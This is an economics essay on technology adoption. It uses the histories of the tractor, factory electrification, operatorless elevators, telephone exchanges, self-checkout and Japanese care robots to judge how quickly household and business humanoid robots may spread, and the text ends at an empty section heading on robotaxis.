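The history of the farm tractor helps test whether buyers are wrong to wait. A tractor's inflation-adjusted price was about the same in the 1940s and 1950s as in the 1920s, yet American farmers bought tractors much faster in the later period. Studies using the threshold model concluded that farmers had been too slow to buy. One estimated that in 1929, for every Corn Belt farmer who owned a tractor, there was another who should have bought one but hadn't.

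*Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, by Manuelli and Seshadri, concludes instead that the slow spread of the tractor can be explained without ignorance, shortage of credit or difficulty in renting. Its model leaves out these obstacles and has farmers choose the most profitable mix of tractors, horses, labour and land. Manuelli and Seshadri used actual wages, interest rates, prices and running costs from 1910 to 1960, and estimated tractor quality from the features of nearly every tractor model sold between 1919 and 1955. The model closely reproduced the slow pace of adoption.

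Wages were part of the reason tractors were slow to replace horses. Real farm wages stagnated until about 1930, fell by half by 1934, and doubled between 1940 and 1950. Working with horses took a lot of labour, so it became unprofitable only once labour was expensive. When Manuelli and Seshadri held wages at their 1910 level, their model gave about 30% too few tractors in the late 1950s.

Quality mattered even more. The index of tractor quality more than doubled between 1920 and 1955. With quality held at its 1910 level, the model predicted far too few tractors in every decade. So a farmer who declined a tractor in 1920 was turning down a much worse machine than he could have bought in 1950.

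Manuelli and Seshadri chose the model's parameters to match the stock of tractors in 1910 and 1960, so the close fit supports the theory only for the years in between. The model also predicted a steeper fall in the number of horses after 1940 than occurred. The model shows that wages and tractor quality are enough to explain the delay, but some farmers could still have lacked credit or misjudged the machine.

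Early tractors couldn't do every job that horses did, and many farms kept both for years (Olmstead and Rhode 2001, *The Diffusion of the Tractor in American Agriculture*). Similarly, a family with an early home robot would probably still pay a cleaner to do the bathrooms, and so would save less than you would expect from the list of chores the robot can do.

If home robots are adopted the way tractors were, slow sales in the next few years will mostly be due to the robots' limited abilities. Rising wages for cleaners would speed adoption. A recession could slow it, because people who lose work have less money and more time to do their own housework.

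### Waiting for next year's model

A robot can be worth its price and still be a bad purchase today. If the same robot will cost $16,000 next year, a buyer who waits loses a year of help but saves $4,000. David and the economist Trond Olsen worked out the rule for a machine that never wears out. One should buy when

$$B\ge (i+g)\,P$$

where B is the yearly benefit, P the current price, i the interest rate and g the rate at which the buyer expects the price to fall. A better robot at the same price has the same effect as a price cut.

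Suppose NEO wears out, losing a fifth of its usefulness each year, and interest is 6%. If the price of new robots stays the same, owning one for the first year costs $5,200, including the loss in resale value. If new robots become 10% cheaper during the year, the cost rises to $6,800, and if they become 20% cheaper, to $8,400. With housework valued at $20 an hour, the robot would have to save the household about eight hours a week to cover $8,400, plus any time spent supervising it.

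Buyers have good reason to expect robots to improve. 1X introduced NEO's touch-sensitive hands within nine months of opening preorders. XPeng and Boston Dynamics face the same problems that delayed Tesla's Optimus, according to Lambert, so their robots are likely to change too. Software updates can improve robots that people already own, but they can't add hardware such as touch sensors in the fingers.

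Manufacturers learn to build robots more cheaply by building more of them, so if most households wait for lower prices, prices will fall more slowly, which can prolong the wait. Enthusiasts and businesses that buy early help lower the price for everyone else.

Renting removes much of the reason to wait. TechRadar notes that customers pay the $499 a month until they return the robot, and the payments don't go toward buying it. Merritt reports a six-month minimum, so a family can spend about $3,000 to find out how much housework NEO does. The total rent equals the purchase price after 40 months, four months after the warranty ends. Over five years, renting costs nearly $10,000 more than buying. But on the assumptions above, renting is the better deal for the first year if prices are falling by more than about 5% a year.

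Someone has to bear the loss when a robot becomes outdated. Manuelli and Seshadri's model includes a similar loss in the rental price of tractors, so they cost more to rent when people expect better ones soon. 1X will have to charge enough rent to cover the loss on old NEO robots that customers return, unless it can update them or use them elsewhere. It has sold the first robots outright and planned to ship the rented ones later, so early buyers bear most of the risk of this loss.

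### Hotels and care homes

A business can use a robot for far more of the day than a household can. The table compares a household that runs NEO for three hours a day with a hotel that runs it for 16, which leaves time for charging. In both cases, the robot works at a fifth of a person's speed.

| | Household | Hotel |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of human work replaced a year | 219 | 1,168 |
| Cost per human hour at NEO's rent | $27 | $5 |
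| Cost per human hour if a $20,000 robot wears out after 5,475 hours | $18 | $18 |

Each hour of the robot's work costs the hotel less than a fifth of what it costs the family if both pay the same rent. If a cleaner costs the hotel $25 an hour, including all employment costs, the robot replaces about $29,000 of labour a year.

The last row of the table assumes that a robot wears out after 5,475 hours of use, which is five years in the home but less than one year in the hotel. On that assumption, the hotel's only remaining advantage is the interest it saves. A real robot's useful life will depend on both hours and age, because motors and gears wear with use but a robot also becomes outdated even when idle. The durability of joints and hands therefore matters more to a hotel than to a family, and manufacturers have published little about it.

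Hotels and care homes would also struggle to find a robot 16 hours of suitable work a day. Guests want their rooms cleaned between late morning and mid-afternoon, and care home residents need the most help around meals and bedtime. Laundry, corridor floors and restocking can wait until night, so a robot that handles those jobs would be easier to keep busy than one that only makes beds.

Businesses can still pay for robots more easily than households can, because the wages they save are cash. They can also pay for a robot that is too expensive for almost any home, if it works fast enough. Agility's Digit 5, for example, would cost about $102,000 a year to rent. Working 16 hours a day, it would need to reach about 70% of a person's speed to do the same work for the same cost as employees paid $25 an hour.

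## The electric motor and the cost of rearranging a workplace

A hotel or care home that can afford a robot may have to change its rooms, storage and rotas before the robot saves much money. Economists call this spending on layout, training and procedures complementary investment. Their standard example is the electric motor, which took decades to transform factories. Thomas Edison opened public power stations in London and New York in 1881–82, and manufacturers probably first used motors to drive machinery in 1883. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) used census figures to trace what happened next.

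| Year | Electric motors' share of the power driving US factory machinery |
|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% |
| 1909 | 25% |
| 1919 | 53% |
| 1929 | 78% |

Electric motors supplied half of all factory power about 35 years after factories first used them. Their share rose from 10% to 50% in about 16 years, which was slower than the refrigerator's spread through American homes but a little faster than the washing machine's.

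### From shafts to wires

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned steel shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts carried the power down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts turned all day, even when only one machine was in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory. Workers also had to tighten the belts and fill thousands of small oilers.

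The first factories to go electric mostly replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts that drove the machines. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, a single motor drove 1,200 looms with power from a dam upriver. The mill could now use cheap power from a distance, but nothing changed on the factory floor. One shoe factory in Maine kept such a system until 1962.

From the 1890s, some factories divided their machines into groups and gave each group its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's works in Schenectady used 43 motors to turn about a mile of shafting. With this "group drive", a factory could switch off the machines it wasn't using, and a breakdown stopped only one group. Many owners also paid less for fire insurance, because belts no longer ran through holes in the floors. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20–25%, but Devine found that energy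 made up only 0.5–3% of production costs, so the coal saving was worth less than 1% of those costs.

The larger gains came from "unit drive", which put a motor on every machine. It usually cost more to install than group drive, because each motor had to be strong enough for its machine's heaviest load. But engineers could arrange machines in the order of the work instead of along a shaft. Moving materials accounted for over a fifth of the average factory's wage bill, according to a 1934 estimate, so a better layout could save a lot of labour. Without belts overhead, factories also had room for cranes and better lighting. The US Government Printing Office fitted 40 more presses into the same building.

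In 1901 the engineer Francis Crocker reported that electric motors often raised output by 20–30% or more with the same machines, floor space and workers. Crocker had co-founded a company that made motors, and the figures came from manufacturers who chose to report them, so the typical gain was probably smaller.

### Why factory owners waited

In 1990, Paul David, whose threshold model explained the slow spread of the reaper, made the electric motor's slow adoption famous among economists. He blamed the delay mainly on the "unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants" (quoted in Pethokoukis, 2023, *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*).

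An owner who has already paid for a factory compares its running costs with the full cost of a new one. If c is the running cost per unit of output and k is the cost of buildings and equipment per unit, it pays to scrap a working steam factory only when

$$c_{\text{electric}}+k_{\text{electric}}<c_{\text{steam}}$$

A newcomer has to pay for a factory either way, so the right-hand side also includes k for steam. Suppose a steam factory spends $80 per unit on running costs and $20 on buildings and equipment. An electric factory that gets 10% more output from the same spending costs $91 per unit in total. The newcomer saves $9 by choosing electricity, but the owner of an existing steam factory would spend $91 to avoid $80 in running costs. At 25% more output, the electric factory costs $80 and the owner breaks even. David's explanation therefore works well if the gains were modest, but less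 well if they were as large as Crocker reported.

Electricity was also expensive or unavailable in many places. In 1909, factories generated their own power for 64% of their motor capacity. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, say electrification gained real momentum after 1914–17, when regional utilities' prices fell substantially in real terms. By 1919, utilities supplied 57% of motor capacity. Small firms benefited most, since many had been renting space in buildings where the landlord supplied power from a shaft.

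Factories needed new buildings to gain the full benefit. The best layout for unit drive was a long single storey through which materials could flow in one direction, but many old factories had several floors arranged around a steam engine. The new buildings could be lighter and cheaper, because their walls and roofs didn't have to support heavy shafts. Owners built many of them in the 1920s, when investment conditions were good.

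Few people knew how to design such factories. David argued that enough architects and electrical engineers had to gain experience by working out the details for many kinds of plant. The machines also had to change. In 1904, several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their models for individual motors, and a 1928 textbook still described building the motor into the machine as a trend. The BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* adds that owners may have struggled to imagine a factory organized differently.

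Utilities reduced the risk for manufacturers. From 1905, Detroit Edison lent them motors and designed and installed the system for free. Companies that rent out robots and help set them up are doing something similar, although the rental doesn't cover the cost of rebuilding the room around the robot.

### The surge of the 1920s

Productivity in American manufacturing grew much faster once unit drive became common. Total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital, had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades, but grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. It rose 76% over that decade, compared with 22% in the private economy as a whole.

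David and Wright link the surge to motors partly because it was so widespread. Growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause rather than unrelated inventions. Factories also began to produce more for each dollar of buildings and equipment, reversing a long decline, and this improvement was greater in industries that electrified more. One would expect this if unit drive allowed lighter buildings and kept machines running more of the time.

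Wages were also rising in these years, as war and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe. After 1920, industrial wages were 50–70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier, so employers had a strong reason to save labour whether or not they used electricity. David and Wright think rising wages and electrification reinforced each other, which makes it hard to say how much effect either would have had alone. In later estimates, electrification accounts for between a quarter and half of the decade's productivity growth in manufacturing.

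Countries that electrified later did it faster. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the decade its factories used electric power about as widely as American ones. British firms could copy methods that American engineers had spent decades working out. But annual growth in British manufacturing productivity rose only from 0.6% before the First World War to 1.9% between 1924 and 1937. David and Wright suggest that American firms gained more partly because they had more experience of high wages and could hire more high-school graduates, who were easier to train in new routines.

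### Tests with local and factory records

For decades, economists had to study electrification through national and industry totals, because the US government's records of individual factories for the period had been destroyed. Damron (2025), in *Gains from factory electrification*, instead used reports that North Carolina collected from manufacturers. They cover 714 cotton mills between 1905 and 1926, when the share using electricity rose from 5% to 83%.

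Textile mills that electrified raised their output per worker by about 10% and their total factor productivity by about 9%, compared with mills that did not. Damron followed the same mills over time, so lasting differences such as a better location can't explain the gain. A 9% gain at every American factory during the 1920s would account for only about 15% of the decade's productivity surge. Other industries may have gained more. Among 1,140 factories outside textiles that Damron followed from 1915 to 1920, those that electrified raised output per worker by about a quarter.

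David's argument also implies that partial electrification should achieve little, and Damron's results support this. Mills that ran entirely on electricity were about 11% more productive than mills without it, while mills that combined it with steam or water showed no clear gain. This comparison is weaker than the previous one because it is between different mills, and the partly electrified ones were much larger. The records also contain no floor plans. Extra machinery and power explain little of the gains, so Damron infers that better layouts caused them.

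New mills were much quicker to electrify. Of 136 that opened or changed hands after 1919, all but 19 used electricity, and three of those 19 had taken over old factories. By 1929, purchased electricity supplied 77% of the power in North Carolina's cotton mills, compared with 41% in Massachusetts, where the industry was older.

The main challenge to David is *Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020). It compares industries that used a lot of power with industries that used little, in counties near early hydroelectric plants and in counties farther away. If cheap electricity mattered, the heavy power users should have pulled ahead most in the counties near the plants, and by 1900 they had. By 1920, nearby hydropower had widened the labour productivity gap between the two kinds of industry by about 10%.

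Within about ten years, factories near hydropower also used more capital per worker, employed a wider range of occupations, and had fewer medium-skilled craftsmen. When Fiszbein and colleagues ignored location and compared only industries, they found the same long delay as earlier researchers. They conclude that electricity raised productivity quickly wherever it was cheap, but slowly in the country as a whole because most places had to wait for it.

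If redesign and learning caused most of the delay in electrifying factories, robots would spread slowly through workplaces even after they became cheap. If the main cause was the price and supply of electricity, workplaces could reorganize within a decade of getting affordable robots. The evidence now favours a large role for price and supply, but it doesn't rule out David's account, because Fiszbein and colleagues measured changes in staff and capital, not whether factories had switched to unit drive, and the old mills in Damron's study still changed more slowly than new ones.

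In the abstract of *Computer and Dynamo*, David warns that the analogy between the electric motor and information technology has many limitations if taken literally. David and Wright add that the spread of a new technology depends on business decisions and public policies that nobody can predict from an earlier technology's adoption curve. A forecast that gives robots 40 years because motors took 40 years would therefore misuse their work.

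### The productivity J-curve

Reorganizing costs money before it brings any benefit. Staff spend time learning and fixing problems instead of producing, so productivity falls at first and rises later, a path that economists call the productivity J-curve. If productivity falls by a fraction d for m years and then settles at a fraction g above its old level, the time needed to make up the loss after the dip ends is about

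$$\frac{d\,m}{g}\ \text{years}$$

A firm that lost 5% a year for two years and then gained 4% a year would take another two and a half years to recover the loss.

The best recent evidence comes from AI in American factories. For *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) surveyed manufacturers with the US Census Bureau in 2017 and 2021. Factories that used more AI were less productive at first. A one-standard-deviation increase in AI use, a typical difference between factories, was associated with 1.3% lower total factor productivity.

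A second method, meant to isolate cause and effect, gave a loss of 44%. That estimate applies only to businesses that were on the edge of adopting AI, and McElheran and colleagues don't consider it typical. It is so large that its direction is safer to rely on than its size.

The losses had physical causes as well as accounting ones. Factories that adopted AI built up stocks of half-finished goods, bought more industrial robots and cut staff. Older factories did worst, and about half of their loss came from abandoning management practices that had worked well. Over the following four years, early adopters that survived grew faster on average. Employment rose by 0.8% with greater AI use but fell by 1.5% in manufacturing as a whole.

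These surveys predate ChatGPT and mostly concern software that makes predictions, such as systems that detect defects in photographs of products. They also don't show when the gains overtook the losses. Still, established sites had more trouble than new ones, as in Damron's findings.

McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* that only 22.8% of factories used any AI in 2021. The reasons managers gave most often for not using it were its cost and the lack of a suitable use. The most productive factories were no more likely than others to adopt AI, but factories with well-organized production were more likely to.

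### Can humanoids avoid the redesign?

The usual argument for building robots in human shape is that buildings and tools are already designed for human bodies. A humanoid can in principle climb the stairs, open the fridge and use the same knives and trolleys as the person it replaces. Its buyer would not have to scrap a serviceable building, so David's main cause of delay would not apply.

A robot that simply replaces a worker can also save much more than a motor that replaced a steam engine. Suppose wages take 30% of a restaurant's sales and half of that goes to kitchen staff. If robots did a third of the kitchen work at half the cost, the restaurant would save 2.5% of its sales. Factories that adopted group drive cut their costs by at most about 0.75% through lower coal use. Factory owners could reasonably ignore that saving, but 2.5% of sales would be a large part of many restaurants'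 profit.

Employers still have to rearrange workplaces for humanoid robots. A warehouse that uses Agility's Digit robots has to set aside space for the cages or zones around them and change how goods move in and out. Better sensors should remove that need. Even with a fully capable robot, someone would still have to decide which jobs it does, put supplies where it can find them and train the staff who work beside it.

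A business can also miss much of the benefit of warehouse robots by keeping its old layout. In a traditional warehouse, workers walk along aisles to collect goods. A humanoid robot could do the walking, but the long routes would remain. Kiva Systems, which Amazon bought in 2012, built low, wheeled robots that lift whole shelving units and bring them to a worker who stands in one place. This removes most of the walking and lets the warehouse pack its shelves closer together. The robots have no hands or legs, and they drive over a flat floor that is closed to people.

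If other workplaces follow the same path, humanoids could resemble the large motors that turned the old shafts. They would spread first because they require few changes to the workplace, then lose ground to simpler machines in buildings designed for those machines. This would lower forecasts of humanoid sales, but not of robots in general. The shift could take a long time, since engineers were still defending group drive in 1926.

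Buildings change slowly because owners usually wait until a refit is due. The table assumes that refits are spread evenly over time and that every one includes the new design from the first year. The intervals between refits are round guesses.

| Place | What a robot could do in the existing layout | What a redesign might add | Years between refits | Years until half have the new design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
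| Restaurant kitchen | Washing up, chopping, cleaning at night | Ingredient dispensers, enclosed cooking machines, a robot-only area | 10 | 5 |
| Hospital ward | Fetching supplies, moving linen and waste | Automatic stores, separate delivery routes | 25 | 12–13 |
| Home | Laundry, tidying, loading the dishwasher | Robot-friendly cupboards and appliances | 20 for the kitchen | 10 |

### A restaurant kitchen

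A humanoid could use a restaurant's pans and sinks, but it might not fit between the cooks. Many kitchens have narrow aisles and are busiest for a few hours, when a slow robot would block a station that a faster person needs. Robots would be easiest to introduce for washing up in a corner, or for cleaning and preparation when the kitchen is quiet. That limits the saving, because restaurants need most of their staff during the rush.

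A kitchen built for robots could do more, perhaps with fixed arms and conveyors instead of humanoids. But reorganizing a working restaurant is risky. If the changeover cost 5% of sales for six months and then saved 2.5% of sales, the owner would need another year to recover the loss, and longer to pay for the equipment. A restaurant with a thin profit margin might not last that long.

Restaurant chains have a big advantage. One team of engineers can develop a kitchen in a few test restaurants and copy it to thousands of others, so the shortage of know-how that held back electric factories would matter less. Engineers could also use AI to test layouts in simulation. New restaurants open often, and like North Carolina's new cotton mills, they have no old equipment to write off. Independent restaurants in old buildings would probably be years behind.

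### A hospital ward

Hospitals already have wide doors, lifts and level floors, because staff have to move beds and trolleys. Robots gain little from having legs there, and wheeled ones have been delivering supplies in hospitals for years. For these jobs, a ward needs few physical changes beyond connecting the robot to the lifts and automatic doors.

Changing the work itself is harder. Suppose a robot that fetches supplies saves six nurses half an hour each per shift. The hospital still needs all six, because each has patients to look after the whole time. The patients may get better care, but the wage bill stays the same. To save money, the hospital would have to give the robot whole jobs, such as restocking every ward at night, and then change its rotas. Factories faced a similar problem when they ran some machines on electricity and the rest on steam.

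A hospital can't let a ward's performance fall for a year while staff learn a new system. It would have to try robots on one ward at a time and keep the old procedures as a backup, which makes the change safer but slower and more expensive. Rebuilding a ward around robots would mostly have to wait for a major renovation or a new hospital.

### A home

The argument that humanoids can work in a building without redesigning it is strongest in homes. Many homes have stairs, which rule out most wheeled robots, and every kitchen is different. A family would still have to clear the floors, choose a place for dirty laundry and show the robot where things go. If that took ten hours and the family valued its time at $20 an hour, the preparation would cost $200, or 1% of the price of 1X's NEO.

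Families also have less to gain from a redesign than businesses do. A factory that moves materials faster can make more goods, but a household that empties its dishwasher in half the time still has only one load of dishes. Few people would rebuild a kitchen to save that time. New building alone would take decades to change the housing stock, which grows by about 1% a year.

If a robot couldn't climb stairs or open stiff drawers, the family would have to rearrange its home to suit the robot, without an engineer to help and often without a landlord's permission. A humanoid that worked well in an ordinary home would avoid the kind of kitchen changes that slowed the adoption of dishwashers, so the need to rearrange would probably slow the adoption of capable robots less in homes than in restaurants or hospitals.

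## What happened when machines replaced service workers

In services, the customer is often in the room with the worker, so a machine that takes over the work can also change what the customer has to do. Factories' customers didn't have to do anything differently when the factories switched to electric motors. Machines have taken over at least part of the work of elevator operators, telephone operators, cashiers, care workers and taxi drivers. Elevators and telephone exchanges took many decades to go from the first working machine to wide use, and self-checkout took about twenty years. Robotaxis and robots that lift care home residents are still not in wide use.

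### Elevators without operators

By about 1900, people in some private houses and small apartment buildings could ride push-button elevators without an operator, according to Elevator World's *The History of Operatorless Elevators*. In a later part of the same history, Gray lists eight steps that each ride required, including opening and closing the doors by hand at both ends. The car answered only one call at a time and had to travel slowly to stop level with the floor, so it could not have handled the morning rush in an office tower.

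Engineers took half a century to remove these limits. In the early 1920s they found a way to make fast cars stop level with the floor. In 1925, engineers at Otis, a leading US elevator maker, designed "collective control", which stores every call so that the car can pick up everyone going the same way. Some busy buildings used operators at rush hour and push buttons for the rest of the day. Powered doors existed by then, but only elevators with an operator had them. Gray suggests the doors may not have been safe enough to leave to passengers.

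*The Evolution of Elevators*, by the Otis engineer Nichols, dates automatic doors to 1948 and the first operatorless elevator to 1950, in an oil company's building in Dallas. Simpler operatorless elevators had existed for decades, so 1950 is better read as the date for large offices. Time reported in *GOODS & SERVICES* that, according to Otis, a system it installed in Evanston, Illinois, was the first to make self-service practical in busy offices. An electronic controller sent more cars up in the morning and more down in the evening. The system cost only 2½% more to install than elevators with operators.

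A popular version of this history gives more weight to fear and a strike. New Hampshire Public Radio (2015) described people walking into the driverless elevators of 1900, looking for the operator and walking out again. It also reported that a 1945 strike by New York's elevator operators cost the city $100 million in lost taxes. According to the union's own account, 32BJ SEIU's *Our History*, the strike lasted six days and about 1.5 million New Yorkers would not cross the picket lines.

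But New York's operators had already held a longer strike. In March 1936, more than 10,000 of them returned to work in 2,500 buildings after a fortnight, according to the Wanganui Chronicle's *NEW YORK STRIKE ENDS* (1936). Landlords then had no automatic elevator that could cope with a busy office, and the job kept growing. The U.S. Census Bureau counted these numbers of elevator operators:

| 1930 | 1940 | 1950 | 1960 | 1970 |
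|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68,000 | 87,000 | 97,000 | 77,000 | 37,000 |

Two-thirds of the fall came in the 1960s, at least fifteen years after the 1945 strike. The strike may have made New York's landlords more eager to automate, but it poorly explains a national decline that came so late.

Rising wages fit the timing of automation better. In 1927 an Otis employee said that running two elevators around the clock took four operators, who cost about $4,000 a year, or $1,000 each. In the mid-1960s the Empire State Building planned to spend $2 million on 58 automatic elevators and dismiss 65 of its 100 operators. Its managers expected to recover the money within five years, which implies a saving of at least $6,000 a year per operator dismissed. Adjusted for inflation, that is more than three times the 1927 cost.

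Fear caused some delay even after the machines were good enough. In 1954 Westinghouse fitted an elevator in a New York office building with a recorded voice that told passengers to press a button, and Otis introduced its own version a year later. Elevator World's *Talking Elevators* quotes a New Yorker article from the time saying that owners of new buildings were paying operators to run automatic elevators until tenants felt brave enough to push the buttons themselves. These owners had already bought the machines, so fear delayed the savings on wages more than it delayed installation.

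Elevator operators had also done work that went unnoticed until they were gone. Passengers often crowded into cars that had no operator, and the 1955 US safety code added a design requirement to address this, according to ASME's *Safety Standards Enable Elevators to Reach New Heights*. But the job involved few other tasks. The economist James Bessen found that automation had since eliminated only one of the 270 occupations in the 1950 census, that of elevator operator, Quartz reported.

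### Telephone exchanges

Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented an automatic telephone switch in 1889. The first exchange to use his system opened in La Porte, Indiana, in 1892, according to *Goodbye, Operator* (Price, 2019). AT&T, which came to run nearly 80% of American telephones, installed its first dial telephones in 1919. Its network was 32% dial by 1930 and 60% by 1940, so it passed 50% in about 1937. AT&T replaced its last local operators, on an island off California, in 1978.

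AT&T was slow to replace telephone operators with automatic switches, even though it had money, skilled managers and its own equipment factory. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) used the company's archives to find out why. One reason was that the early switches were not good enough. AT&T tested them in the early 1900s and found that they saved little money and gave no better service. They did not match operators for speed and accuracy until the late 1910s. In 1917 AT&T began recommending them for large cities, where its engineers expected to need 70–80% fewer operators.

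The other obstacle was that operators did much more than connect calls. They timed calls, wrote billing tickets, looked up numbers and helped people whose calls had failed. To replace them, AT&T had to reassign this work and supply new telephones, numbers and directories, and sometimes new buildings. Callers in big cities had been asking for an exchange by name, which a dial with only numbers didn't allow. AT&T printed letters beside the numbers so callers could dial the first three letters of the name.

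Customers also had to learn to dial. AT&T taught them through newspapers, radio, film shows and demonstrations. Some customers resented having to do the operator's job.

Feigenbaum and Gross describe the problem with a model. A company carries out several activities, each of which combines a task of its own, such as billing, with one task that they all share, such as connecting calls. The cost of activity i is

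$$g_i=1-\frac{\alpha}{2}(\gamma_0+\gamma_i)-\beta\,[\gamma_0=\gamma_i]$$

Here γ₀ is 1 if a machine does the shared task and 0 if a person does, and γᵢ is defined the same way for the activity's own task. Each machine saves α/2. The term in square brackets is 1 when both tasks use the same method, which saves a further β because the tasks then fit together.

Suppose each machine saves 5 cents on the dollar and a good fit between the two tasks saves 8 cents. The activity costs 92 cents when people do both tasks and 82 cents when machines do both. If the company automates only the shared task, it loses the saving from fit and the cost rises to 95 cents. Automating one task alone loses money whenever the saving from fit (β) is greater than the saving from one machine (α/2), even if the machine is cheaper than the worker. This may also be why the North Carolina cotton mills that combined electricity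 with steam or water showed no clear gain.

In a present-day example from Feigenbaum and Gross, a restaurant robot that carries plates replaces only part of a waiter's job, and somebody still has to take orders, clear tables and bring the bill at the right moments. A robot that scans supermarket shelves for missing products is easier to introduce because its work hardly affects anyone else's.

After AT&T had worked out how to convert an exchange to automatic switching, it took almost sixty years to convert them all, mainly because machines saved much less in small exchanges. An exchange with Q subscribers has Q(Q − 1)/2 possible connections, so one with 45,000 subscribers has more than a billion. If the cost of manual switching grows with the number of connections, doubling the subscribers roughly quadruples the saving from a machine. Many Americans lived in small places where automatic equipment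 was hardly worth buying. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities studied had at least some automatic service, compared with 7% of those outside the largest 500.

Small independent companies had used Strowger's system first, partly because a rural exchange could not easily keep an operator on duty all night. Even if the machine was no better than an operator, it could provide service at hours when there would otherwise be none.

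Historians disagree about the role of wages. Price thinks the rise in wages during and after the First World War was probably the most important reason AT&T changed its mind about dial service. Feigenbaum and Gross found that cities where more young women had jobs, a sign of competition for operators, were no more likely to get dial service early. Both could be right if a national rise in wages led AT&T to start introducing dial service and city size then determined which cities got it first.

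Britain opened its first automatic telephone exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976. Australia's dates were 1912 and 1991. Feigenbaum and Gross take this as evidence that the delay was not peculiar to AT&T, which might have been slow because it was a regulated monopoly. But the British and Australian networks were state monopolies, so the comparison can't show whether competition would have been faster.

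The total number of telephone operators was a poor indicator of how far automation had spread. When a city converted to automatic switching, its operating staff fell by nearly half, but Price reports that the national total rose from about 178,000 in 1920 to 342,000 in the middle of the century because people made so many more calls. Robots could likewise spread for years through a growing service, such as elderly care, before the number of workers fell.

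### Self-checkout

Supermarkets began scanning barcodes in 1974. Feigenbaum and Gross point out that, besides the scanners, shops needed stock software and trained staff, and suppliers had to print the codes. Self-checkout builds on all of this. A Kroger supermarket near Atlanta tried it in 1986, but it did not become common until the 2000s. By the early 2020s most large supermarket chains in the United States and Britain had it.

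Early self-checkout machines were expensive, and shops had to find room for them. Loose fruit had no barcode, the scales that checked bagged goods often raised false alarms, and someone had to check the age of customers buying alcohol. To handle these problems, shops had one employee watch several machines, so a mistake usually delayed the customer only briefly.

Self-checkout automates only part of a cashier's job. The machine adds up the prices and takes the money, while the customer does the scanning and packing. Many people accept this because the queue is shorter or they would rather not talk to anyone. But customers have less reason than a cashier to scan every item. Some steal by leaving things unscanned or entering expensive fruit as cheap fruit, others make honest mistakes, and the shop often can't tell which has happened.

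These losses can easily cancel the saving. If cashiers cost a shop 2% of its sales and self-checkout halves that, the shop saves $1 on every $100 of goods that go through the machines. If losses from unpaid goods rise by more than $1 per $100, the shop would have done better to keep the cashiers, even if the machines were free.

Some retailers have cut back on self-checkout. In 2023 Booths, a supermarket chain in northern England, announced it would remove self-checkout from all but two of its 28 shops, mainly because customers disliked it. In 2024 Target limited self-checkout to ten items in most of its US stores. Also that year, Dollar General, an American discount chain, removed it from thousands of stores to reduce losses. Most other large chains kept their machines, often adding cameras and staff.

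The shops could easily go back to cashiers because they still had ordinary tills and could hire again. AT&T could not have gone back to operators so easily after changing every telephone in a city. Like the shops, a restaurant that puts a robot in an unchanged kitchen could send it back, so the number of robots in use may fall as well as rise in the early years.

### Care robots in Japan

Japan has promoted robots in elderly care more actively than almost any other country, because it has too few care workers. In 2015 the central government began giving prefectures money to subsidize the robots (Stanford University, 2026). By the 2018 financial year, 36 of the 47 prefectures offered subsidies, typically half the price of a robot up to 100,000 yen, or about $1,000 (VoxEU's *Robots and labour in the service sector*).

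Official lists of care robots include machines that few people would recognize as robots. Transfer robots help staff lift residents, mobility robots help residents walk, and monitoring robots are mostly bed pads, cameras and other sensors that warn staff when somebody may be about to fall. Experience Life reports that almost three-quarters of Japan's nursing homes had at least one of these three types in 2022, most often monitoring robots, though that share may apply only to the homes in one survey. In a 2019 national survey of care institutions, only about one in ten had introduced any care robot. Some of the difference may be real growth, but much of it probably comes from differences in who answered and what they counted.

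*Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka, 2021) used 2017 data to compare staffing at about 860 Japanese nursing homes. Homes with robots had 3–8% more staff than those without, according to APARC's summary, *Robot Adoption Brings Benefits to Japan's Aging Society*. A richer or better-run home might have both more robots and more staff, so the researchers also used differences in robot subsidies between prefectures as a natural experiment. If homes in prefectures with generous subsidies bought more robots and also had more staff, and nothing else about those prefectures affected staffing, the robots were probably the cause.

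The World Economic Forum's *What we can learn from Japan's adoption of robots* (2021) estimates that robots doubled the number of care workers on non-regular contracts, often part-time or temporary, and had no clear effect on the number of regular staff. Care homes also had less trouble keeping their workers. Doubling is too much to expect everywhere. The estimate applies to homes that bought robots because of a subsidy of about $1,000, and prefectures that subsidized robots may also have helped homes recruit in other ways.

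A later study, *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, 2025), is more convincing because it followed the same homes over time. It again found higher employment and better retention in homes with robots, especially monitoring robots. Mobility robots were associated with more falls, according to the researchers' summary for the Cato Institute.

For *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), the anthropologist James Wright did months of fieldwork in a nursing home that was trying out three robots: a lifting machine called Hug, a talking humanoid called Pepper and a robotic seal called Paro. Care workers soon stopped using Hug because wheeling it from room to room took longer than lifting a resident by hand. Pepper could lead exercise sessions, but a worker had to stand beside it and copy its movements to get residents to join in. Workers also had to move, clean, charge and watch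 the robots, which ended up in storage.

Wright's results help explain why more robots were associated with more staff, since each machine brought new tasks and replaced few old ones. Sensors spread further because they spare staff some rounds and need little attention. Wright studied only one home, with machines from about 2017, so his results don't rule out a lifting robot that works. But even a good one would not have let a home cut its staff much, because Japanese rules required at least one care worker or nurse for every three residents.

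A facility can therefore use a subsidy to buy a robot and then leave it unused. For nursing homes, the share of sites that own a robot is a particularly bad measure of how much care robots provide.

### Robotaxis

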